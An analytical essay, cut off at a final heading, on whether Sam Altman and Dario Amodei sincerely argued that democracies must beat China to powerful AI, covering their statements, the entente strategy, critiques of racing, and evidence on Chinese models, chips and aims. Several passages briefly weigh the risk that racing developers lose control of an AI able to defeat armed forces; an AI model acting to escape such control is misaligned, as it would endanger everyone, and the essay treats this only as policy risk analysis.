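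Three days before Cain testified, Altman had told his Beijing audience that the world needed Chinese researchers to help make AI safe. The case for a democratic victory was already familiar in June 2023, but Altman was publicly arguing for international oversight instead. Few guest speakers would tell a Chinese audience that China had to lose, but he had made the same argument in OpenAI's May proposal, which he addressed to a general audience.

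Amodei's position in 2023 was closer to his later one. On 25 July, fifteen months before he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, he testified at a Senate hearing on the principles of AI regulation. He asked first for limits on exports of equipment used to develop AI. According to Fox News, he told the senators that the United States had to secure the AI supply chain "in order to maintain its lead" and keep the technology from "bad actors".

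He emphasised a different danger, however. Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), a law firm's summary, records his warning that malign actors could use AI to make biological weapons more easily. He also called for tests of the most powerful models, supported by public money. A "bad actor" in this sense could be a terrorist group as easily as a government. By the time of the 2024 essay, he wanted export limits because of the balance of power between governments.

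This continuity makes it less likely that Aschenbrenner or Trump's election prompted Amodei's essay. Amodei already believed that the United States should keep its lead, and he was asking for export limits more than a year before the election. But his testimony is not strong evidence of his sincerity, because he risked little by recommending more of a policy that the government already favoured.

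### What Altman reportedly told intelligence officials

Altman's public record before 2023 contains much less about China, but he reportedly used the argument in private long before then. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the *New Yorker*, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" They discussed it on a podcast from the national-security publication Lawfare, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

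The two reporters wrote that in 2017 Altman began telling American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. When the officials asked how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things", as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. One official looked into the claim and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

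This would be a very early version of the AGI race argument, five years before ChatGPT. But some parts of the story are better supported than others. The judgement about Altman's motive comes from a single unnamed official. News reports differ on who found that the Chinese project probably did not exist. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, attributes the finding to intelligence agencies, while Landymore attributes it to that one official. An agency's finding would be much stronger evidence, because agencies can draw on secret intelligence from many sources. Landymore also says the official thought Altman had made it all up, but the quoted words don't establish that, since a sales pitch can include rumours the speaker believes.

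Altman might have heard an exaggerated account of the State Council's plan, which came out the same year. If so, he described a published programme for a $150 billion industry as a crash project to build AGI, and he did so to people who might pay OpenAI to respond. He could have made this mistake sincerely, but if he really believed that China had started such a project and wanted billions of dollars to match it, he would have had good reason to find better evidence.

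Altman wanted an AI Manhattan Project before he brought China into the argument. Marantz told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman used the phrase in a May 2015 email to Musk, before the two helped to found OpenAI. In Marantz's reading, such a project needed an enemy, as the original had Nazi Germany, and Altman named China when talking to security officials and Google when talking business. Marantz is a critic interpreting a pattern, and Altman could have sincerely worried about both. But if Marantz is right, Altman was adapting his language to officials seven years before the op-ed.

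### The "countries plan"

The *New Yorker* article also describes a plan that does not fit the argument that democracies must win the AI race. In 2017 Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid an arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI labs that would work with an international body. Brockman reportedly suggested instead that OpenAI could make money from the rivalry between governments, including those in Beijing and Moscow, possibly by getting them to bid against each other for its technology. People inside the company called this the "countries plan".

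Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the logic as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and all end up worse off. Each country would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous if its rivals paid. Hedley said he was appalled that his colleagues were discussing selling a potentially destructive technology to Vladimir Putin. OpenAI dropped the idea after several employees talked about leaving.

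OpenAI called this description "ridiculous". In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, the company said that people had at most "batted around" ideas at a high level for frameworks to encourage cooperation between nations. It denied that anyone had taken such a plan seriously.

Unlike the story about the intelligence officials, this one has named witnesses and some support from documents. Hedley and Clark both worked at OpenAI at the time and spoke on the record. Farrow and Marantz say that documents they reviewed from the period, along with several interviews, show that the executives liked the plan. The documents are useful evidence because they predate the later quarrels about Altman. But they are not public, so outsiders cannot check how firm the plan was. The reasoning attributed to Brockman, that what had worked for nuclear weapons might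 work for AI, is Hedley's impression. Clark now works for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

Aschenbrenner had made the allegation in June 2024, on the Dwarkesh Patel podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. His earlier account makes it less likely that anyone invented the story for the 2026 article. It adds little else, because he joined OpenAI years after 2017 and must have heard about the plan from other people, who may also have spoken to the *New Yorker*.

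If the account is broadly right, some of OpenAI's leaders saw rivalry between states as a way to raise money, and did not yet care much which state paid. Someone who thought that democracies had to win would not have offered the technology to China and Russia. However, the evidence is mainly about Brockman. The evidence about Altman is chiefly Hedley's opinion that Altman worried more about losing staff than about causing a war. OpenAI was also a small non-profit laboratory in 2017, and its leaders may have discussed AGI more loosely than they would once they thought they were close to building it.

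### What was new in 2024

The moral framing predated 2024. Schmidt's commission had linked AI to the future of democracy in 2021, Wang had asked around the end of 2022 whether authoritarianism would prevail, and Cain had titled his testimony after the contest between democracy and totalitarianism. The main policy, restricting China's access to chips, also predated 2024.

Before 2024, investors, defence contractors, former executives and policy analysts had made most of the public case. In 2024 Altman and Amodei, the heads of two companies trying to build AGI, made it themselves, and they had unusual authority because they could claim to know what was coming. Palantir and Scale AI had told officials that China was a threat, but both companies had obvious reasons to want a larger defence budget. Altman and Amodei had spent 2023 warning that their own products could be catastrophic, which probably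 made them more believable when they said that China must not build AGI first.

Altman and Amodei also reached that position in different ways. Amodei seems to have developed a view he already held. In July 2023 he wanted an American lead and export limits, and by October 2024 he had a fuller theory of why they mattered and proposed a coalition to carry it out. His views changed less than the contrast between the May 2023 statement on extinction and the entente strategy suggests.

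If the *New Yorker* is right about 2017, Altman had made the argument to officials seven years before his op-ed brought it to newspaper readers. His 2023 appeals for cooperation then need explaining as much as the op-ed does. He may have thought that ChatGPT had briefly made an international agreement possible, or he may have told each audience what it wanted to hear on both occasions. He could also have wanted a treaty because he feared a Chinese programme, just as American leaders sought treaties with the Soviet Union because they feared it. In that case, he believed in the rivalry throughout, and only his hopes for an agreement changed between 2023 and 2024.

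## Why might someone sincerely conclude that democracies must get there first?

In May 2023 Amodei signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and seventeen months later he urged a coalition of countries to build powerful AI quickly. A person can sincerely hold both positions if they believe that powerful AI is dangerous in anyone's hands but more dangerous in a dictator's, and they see no way to stop the dictator from building it. The case for sincerity rests mostly on Amodei's essays and interviews, because he has explained this reasoning at much greater length than Altman has.

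### The argument

Amodei's argument has five main premises:

1. Powerful AI may arrive within a few years.
2. The first country to have it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and perhaps keep it.
3. An autocracy with that advantage would repress its own people more completely than any government can now, and might conquer others.
4. Democracies can hold a lead for long enough by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them.
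5. A coalition with a secure lead could offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining it, until even its rivals did better by accepting.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that powerful AI would give the country that gets it first a decisive advantage. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that could work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagined a country assigning ten million copies to military strategy, ten million to making drones and ten million to weapons research. He wrote that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

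Nuclear weapons are the obvious objection, since a country that can destroy its attacker's cities is hard to conquer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei replied that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He admitted that these things might not be feasible, but did not want to rely on that. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts that a better model would lead to military domination, and neglects manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. This criticism seems fair, because a three-year lead in software becomes a military lead only after somebody has built the drones, and nobody knows how much AI would speed that up.

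The premise about autocracy starts from the fact that today's dictators need soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders that AI might carry out. Amodei thinks this would be dangerous even if no country won the race, because several powers with equally good AI could each repress their own population, as the rival empires do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A lead for democracies would not by itself help people living under autocracies, which is partly why his strategy includes a bargain as well as a race.

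The premise about chips depends on timing. Early in 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that export controls could not stop a Chinese company from getting tens of thousands of chips, because some smuggling was inevitable. He thought they could stop it from getting a million, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He expected China to catch up in making chips within 10 to 15 years. Withholding American chips therefore helps for a limited time, and matters most if powerful AI arrives before China catches up. Amodei thought the critical period would begin in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

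The conclusion depends on two further assumptions: that no agreement could reliably stop every country from building powerful AI, and that whoever builds it can control it. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, people who expect AI to give one country dominance and people who expect it to cause extinction largely agree on how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree on whether its makers will stay in control.

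Altman's July 2024 op-ed contains a looser version of the argument, without the call for tighter chip controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, and that the more it accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. Altman's plan relied mainly on accelerating. Someone worried about both China and losing control of AI would have had more reason to propose Amodei's plan.

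### The entente strategy

Amodei combined these premises in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He took the word "entente" from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, and noted that the paper laid out roughly the same strategy. So people with no AI models to sell were developing the idea too. People outside the industry also believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Transformer reports that this belief partly drove the Biden administration's efforts to restrict China's access to chips.

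Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead, even a temporary one, to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of powerful AI, for a steadily widening group of countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to stop competing and take the benefits than to fight a stronger enemy.

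Amodei compared offering other countries the benefits of powerful AI to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The comparison also points to a risk, because civilian nuclear technology can help a country build weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada and the United States had helped to supply for peaceful purposes. A coalition that shared powerful AI would face the same difficulty, since a system that can design medicines may also be able to design weapons.

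Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and many people in the West thought liberal democracy had won for good. But he wrote that a victory for liberal democracy was "perhaps not even likely". He saw "no strong reason to believe" that AI would favour democracy or peace in the way he expected it to favour health, and he thought it would probably give autocrats much better propaganda and surveillance. He recalled that American policymakers had wrongly expected trade to liberalise China.

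Amodei's strategy depends on his admission that AI might help tyrants more than their opponents. If AI naturally spread freedom, it would matter much less who built it first. He hoped that AI might come to favour democracy everywhere once democracies controlled the best of it, for instance by giving dissidents a brilliant AI adviser that their governments could not block. The fact that the head of an AI company admitted this about his own product is evidence of sincerity, but only mild evidence, because Washington may be at least as willing to pay for protection against a threat as for a technology that spreads freedom.

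The Chinese government would probably see all this as a plan to overthrow it, because the coalition would arm itself, isolate its enemies, promote democracy and send uncensored AI across their borders. A government that expects the bargain to end its rule has little reason to accept it, although Amodei suggested that rivals eventually would.

Amodei has kept the main idea since then. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that democracies "must lead" in AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* the following month, he described the coalition in more practical terms. Its members would share chips, defend one another and agree on safety rules. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies, then admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally grow to include the whole world.

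### What could have changed by 2024?

A leader could have accepted this argument without learning anything new about China, just by expecting powerful AI sooner. Suppose that in 2022 someone expected it in twenty years. By then China would be making its own advanced chips, so export controls would have little effect on who built it first, and there would be time to negotiate a treaty. If the same person later expected powerful AI by 2027, the controls would look valuable and a treaty would seem much less likely to be agreed in time.

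Expected timelines did shorten between the 2023 expert survey and a similar one in 2022, with the even-odds date moving thirteen years earlier, to 2047. In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), Tegmark called it uncontroversial that timelines had shortened and noted that the forecasting site Metaculus expected a weak form of AGI by 2027. But he was comparing 2024 with five and ten years earlier, and the relevant question here is whether the leaders' own forecasts changed between 2023 and 2024.

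There is not much sign that Altman expected powerful AI much sooner in 2024 than he had in 2023. When he and his colleagues proposed an international authority in May 2023, they thought AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years. In September 2024, he wrote on his website that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away, which is roughly the same timeline for a more powerful system. He became noticeably more confident in January 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but that was six months after his op-ed.

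Amodei's forecasts moved even less. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace* gave 2026 as the earliest likely date for powerful AI, a higher standard on a similar timeline. He also believed early on that a lead could last. An Anthropic pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch in April 2023 and quoted in *The three main doctrines*, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The pitch was about companies, and companies raising money have reason to exaggerate, but the same reasoning extends easily to countries.

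Short timelines help explain why Altman and Amodei could believe in the race, but not why they started talking about it in 2024, because they were already forecasting very capable AI within a decade or less when they signed the extinction statement. They may have become more certain of those forecasts without changing the dates, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had long thought it very important to keep the United States ahead of China, and that this was "not anything new" but the first time he was talking about it. He had already talked about it in his Senate testimony of July 2023, so if his account is right, only the prominence he gave the argument was new.

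Hopes for an agreement with China may also have faded. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Amodei, who had not taken part in any such talks, told ChinaTalk that he understood the Chinese side had shown little interest. He was "relatively skeptical" about cooperation, though he thought it worth trying, and imagined that treaties might make things 10% safer. Such disappointment could lead someone who had favored international oversight to favor a coalition of democracies instead. This explanation fits Altman less well, because he was still calling for dialogue with China in July.

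### A race without a winner

Tegmark published *The Hopium Wars* within days of Amodei's essay. He argued that an American race to AGI would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would then neglect safety to win. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark called this one a "suicide race" because he thought everyone would lose, whichever country finished first. His reason was that AGI would probably arrive before anyone knew how to control it, whether it came in five years or fifteen.

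Tegmark proposed that countries develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific purposes such as medicine or driving. Each government would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft, and developers of AGI would have to show that they could control it before going ahead. He expected the United States and China to do this separately, out of self-interest. They could later align their rules and press other countries to follow.

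Tegmark's plan depends heavily on both governments sharing his view that AGI is uncontrollable. If leaders in either China or the United States thought they could control it, self-interest would give them a reason to build it while the other country waited. His argument is therefore convincing to people who already share his view, but less useful to a government that is unsure and suspects that its rival is more optimistic.

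*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to avoid this problem by taking no position on how likely people are to lose control. It grants the two assumptions behind the race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive and understand what is at stake. It argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

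One danger of racing is war. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would leave them defenceless, they would have good reason to sabotage or attack its data centres before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's phrases "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" as language that would alarm Chinese leaders. China might stay calm if it did not understand the stakes, but those who argue for racing assume that it does. The United States could hardly keep so large a project secret. China might also stay calm if it expected to win the race, but then an American victory would be far from certain.

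Winning the race could be dangerous too. Rivals can respond to gradual improvements, so AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast. Its makers would also be most likely to lose control of it if it improved that fast. A system that could defeat China's armed forces might also be able to defeat America's. If the government did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to ignore courts, elections and Congress.

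Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma. Both sides would most like everyone to hold back, and each races only if it expects the other to. A little arithmetic shows what this requires. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is holding back. Let *G* be how much better it is for both to hold back than to race alone, and *L* how much worse it is to be the only one holding back than for both to race. A state should then hold back if

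*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The state needs to be more than 50% sure of its rival if *L* and *G* are equal, and more than 90% sure if *L* is nine times as large as *G*.

Inspections could make each side more confident that the other isn't building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think they would work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. They are less convincing here, since frontier AI companies develop their most advanced systems with much the same chips, data centres and methods as their commercial products. Inspectors could count the chips but would find it harder to tell what they were being used for.

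Amodei's 2024 essay suggests one way out of the trap. In a footnote, he wrote that AI would probably help build better AI, but less than people imagined. If so, progress would be steadier, developers would have more time to notice problems, and China would have less reason to strike first. Racing would then be less dangerous, but also less urgent, because China would have longer to catch up and being ahead would matter less.

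### Amodei's answer and the main disagreement

Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. But Amodei had become more alarmed on one point. He now thought that AI might be building its own successors without human help within one or two years, which could give whoever was ahead a "runaway advantage". This brought him much closer to the assumptions that Katzke and Futerman had criticised.

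He conceded that taking time to build AI safely was in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. But he called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or even substantially slow the technology. If one company stopped, he argued, others would build it almost as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. Instead he wanted to slow the autocracies by withholding chips, which would give democracies a few years to build more carefully. A year earlier, he had suggested to ChinaTalk that a country with a two-year lead might use six months of it to make its systems safe.

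This is a reasonable answer to part of Tegmark's argument, because a country that is far ahead has less need to neglect safety than one in a close race. But someone still has to use the extra time for safety, and American companies are also racing one another. Amodei wanted laws to restrain all of them. He said American policymakers had largely rejected both these laws and the chip controls he wanted.

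He also warned that powerful AI could destroy democracy from within, and listed democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, among those who might misuse it. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies, and ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He said less about the danger of a pre-emptive attack. In a footnote, he acknowledged that disagreement about whether nuclear deterrence still worked could be destabilising, but did not explain how a coalition seeking military superiority would reassure the countries it meant to overtake.

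The remaining disagreement is mostly about how the risk of losing control of AI compares with the risk of lasting authoritarian rule. Tegmark thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will learn to control AGI in time if companies simply keep scaling up. Amodei thinks the danger is real but, on present arguments, not inevitable or even probable. In the formula above, Amodei's *L* is enormous, because a country that holds back alone may end up under a foreign dictatorship. Tegmark's is close to zero, because if China builds an AGI that nobody can control, Americans are no worse off for having stayed out of the race.

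A reader who commented on Tegmark's essay identified the same disagreement. The reader said Amodei put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5–25%, and guessed that he put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Even if that guess were right, it would not settle whether to race, because that depends on how much racing changes each risk. If, for example, racing cut the chance of lasting authoritarian rule from 50% to 30% but raised the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 20%, it would be worthwhile only if authoritarian rule were more than half as bad as losing control. People can reasonably disagree about this. Dictatorships have usually fallen in the end, while extinction is permanent, but Amodei fears that AI would make a dictatorship permanent too.

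Amodei has since changed his own view of the balance. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Eight months earlier, he had thought that only a slight moderation was possible. He was still just as worried about authoritarian governments. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei also asked Washington in the essay to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He had told ChinaTalk that strong evidence of danger might persuade even rival superpowers to slow down together. The Chinese commerce ministry's hostile response to his essay suggests that a joint slowdown was still far off.

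## Did Chinese AI progress in 2024 justify a change of mind?

Chinese AI models improved quickly in 2024, but the releases that alarmed most Americans came after Altman and Amodei had made their case. Whether their view was reasonable depends on how good Chinese models were at the time, how many advanced chips China could get, and whether anyone there was trying to build AGI. In mid-2024 China had capable models but too few chips, and its government talked mostly about using AI in the economy.

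### What Chinese companies had released

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. The table compares the main Chinese releases with some American ones.

| Date | Event | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| 7 May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 | 125.5 |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | 128.5 |
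| 7 June 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen2 | 125.3 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| **25 July 2024** | **Altman's op-ed** | |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 135.3 |
| 19 September 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5 | 129.3 |
| **October 2024** | **Amodei's essay** | |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek previews a reasoning model | none |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | 142.3 |
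| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | 136.5 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 139.3 |

V3's score is probably too high for its release date, because Epoch gives the same score to an improved version from March 2025.

The capability lag is the time between an American model reaching some level and the first Chinese model matching it. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal, so DeepSeek's V2 matched GPT-4. V2 came out 420 days after GPT-4, a lag of just under 14 months and the longest Epoch found between 2023 and the end of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than OpenAI's o1-preview, which had come out 130 days earlier, a lag of a little over four months. DeepSeek had still not caught up completely, because the full o1 was already out and scored higher than R1.

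These lags are less exact than the dates suggest. Allowing for error, Epoch scores V2 between about 118 and 128 and GPT-4 between about 119 and 130, so V2 may have been clearly worse than GPT-4 or somewhat better. Epoch also calculated these scores later, so in 2024 people mostly had to rely on public leaderboards and developers' reports about their own models, which could mislead even careful readers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, describe GLM-4, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in early 2024, as matching the Western frontier, but Epoch found that no Chinese model reached even GPT-4's level until May.

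When Altman published his op-ed, the best Chinese models were about as good as an American model released sixteen months earlier, and American companies had since released better ones. This was a good reason to take Chinese developers seriously, but there was little sign that they were about to overtake the American companies.

Amodei had more evidence by October. Qwen2.5 had roughly matched GPT-4o within four months of that model's release. But a week before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, OpenAI had opened a new gap with o1-preview, its first "reasoning model", which worked through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek took ten weeks to show a reasoning model, with published scores close to o1-preview's on some mathematics tests, and Alibaba followed eight days later. This quick response was probably the year's best evidence that the American lead was fragile, but it came after both the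 op-ed and the essay.

### Why test scores made China look closer than it was

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the best scores by American and Chinese models on four well-known tests.

| Test | American lead at the end of 2023 | American lead at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 percentage points | 0.3 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 | 8.1 |
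| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.6 | 3.7 |

China clearly gained ground, but these figures make the gain look larger than it was. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores converge even if one model is much better at harder work. A gap in percentage points also can't be converted into months. A country could stay six months behind while its gap on MMLU shrank to nothing, only because the leading models were all approaching full marks.

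Later American government tests show how large the effect can be. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found that the model scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

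Developers also choose which results to publish. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about two months behind the American frontier, but on CAISI's own set it was about eight months behind. Questions from public tests can also end up in a model's training data, which can inflate its scores. CAISI avoided some of these problems by fixing its list of tests in advance and including some unpublished ones. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls and might like to find that China is behind. But CAISI did reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

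CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty on a common scale, on which an extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's V4 scored 800, so the eight-month gap corresponds to 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 12. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

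If the 2024 test results overstated China's progress to a similar degree, a reader at the time could have sincerely believed that China was closer than it was. The heads of AI companies have less of an excuse than newspaper readers, because they employ people to test rival models.

### How many chips could China get?

Chinese developers got advanced chips in several ways in 2024, most importantly by buying them legally from Nvidia. After the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its leading chip with slower connections to other chips. When the United States banned the H800 too a year later, Nvidia designed the weaker H20. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* published analysts' estimates that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s to China that year, about twice the number of comparable chips Huawei was expected to sell.

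Huawei was the main reason to think China might eventually do without Nvidia. In August 2023 it surprised American officials with a phone whose processor came from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC made the processor without the most advanced chipmaking machines, which China could not buy, so production was slow and wasteful. Huawei also sold an AI chip, the Ascend 910B. In October 2024, however, analysts who took one apart found a component made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, which meant that some of what looked like Chinese output had come from Taiwan.

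Smuggling added an unknown number of chips to China's supply. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* described people carrying Nvidia chips into China in their luggage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later estimated that smugglers brought in somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024. With a range that wide, nobody in 2024 could have judged how well the export controls were working from chip counts alone.

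The models Chinese companies built are a better guide. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V2 with about a twentieth of the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-4, a model of similar ability. DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the computation Meta had used for its largest Llama model of July 2024, and V3 was the better model. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that V3 and R1 showed that Chinese firms could develop advanced models despite export controls.

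DeepSeek's success doesn't mean the export controls had no effect. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the model is weak evidence of how a Chinese company would fare once stricter rules had been in force for several years. American companies can also use DeepSeek's methods, and one with ten times as many chips would presumably get a better model. In May 2025 Jack Clark, by then head of policy at Anthropic, said people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities, but that with "arbitrarily large amounts of compute, they might become a closer competitor". Anthropic wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to argue this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not, but he told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

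China's chip shortage has lasted. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, together. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) likewise calls semiconductors China's main constraint. It adds that China could build giant data centres faster and more cheaply than the United States if it had the chips, because in 2024 it generated more electricity than the United States, the European Union and India combined.

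A close look at chips in mid-2024 would have shown that the United States had an important advantage, that China was working hard to remove it, and that gaps in export controls were helping China do so. This strongly supports Amodei's argument for tighter controls. It gives less support to Altman's claim that the world faced an urgent choice between two futures, because a rival short of chips is not obviously about to win.

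### Was China trying to build AGI?

The evidence about China's aims was the weakest part of the case. The government had shown some interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials who lead the Communist Party, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and told officials to guard against the risks. The phrase can mean AGI in the sense Altman and Amodei use, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT.

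Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that China's leaders had never made AGI a national priority, and instead wanted AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports. The government therefore promoted the use of AI by businesses and tried to supply firms of all sizes with data and computing power. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state investment in anything like a Manhattan Project, and found that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. These advisers thought the methods behind ChatGPT were promising but probably not enough to reach it.

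Other specialists broadly agreed. In *Full Stack* (2025), Kyle Chan and his colleagues at RAND described an industrial policy that supported everything from chips to applications, mainly to strengthen the economy. Klaassen and McDonald say that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure, and point to China's 18 fully automated port terminals, with another 27 under construction. A government that believed AGI would soon decide the balance of power would probably have given it priority over automating ports, although heavy investment in ports and factories doesn't rule out a secret AGI programme.

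Much of this analysis appeared in 2025 or later, so Altman and Amodei could not have read it in time. But there was similar evidence in 2024. In July, four days before Altman's op-ed, the Communist Party published a long resolution on economic reform that also proposed a system for overseeing AI safety. The following month Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that concern about catastrophic risks was spreading from Chinese scientists to policymakers. A leader who looked into the Chinese government's views that summer could have found reasons to expect some cooperation. Altman may have noticed some of them, since he called for dialogue with China in the op-ed.

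Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the strongest version of this criticism in a book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat. They also note that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. DeepSeek publishes its best models for anyone to download, which would be strange if it expected the technology to give China a decisive advantage. Publishing makes more sense for a company that is behind and wants customers, although DeepSeek could stop if it ever took the lead. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed.

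The main weakness in Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is that Chinese companies may want AGI even if the government doesn't. Liang said in the same July 2024 interview that AGI was DeepSeek's goal, and the founders of Zhipu and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had similar ambitions. The American government had no AGI programme in 2024 either, but American companies were trying to build it. If a private Chinese company succeeded, the Communist Party could take control of its AGI whether or not the Party had planned for it.

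But a company without strong state support is a weaker competitor. DeepSeek couldn't buy the chips it wanted, and in 2024 the government had not given it the share of the country's supply that a national programme would get. So the evidence that Chinese companies wanted AGI is a reason to worry about what China might do later, once its leaders saw what was possible, but it is poor evidence that the Chinese state was already racing.

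Official interest in AI did grow after 2024. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on the day DeepSeek released R1, and attended a meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping four weeks later. By October 2025 NBC News was reporting that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite that report but still doubt that China is racing. They warn that it may feel forced to race if Americans keep saying that a race is on. If that happened, the American claims would have helped cause the race, so China's later behaviour would be weak evidence that Altman and Amodei had been right in 2024.

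### DeepSeek's R1 came too late

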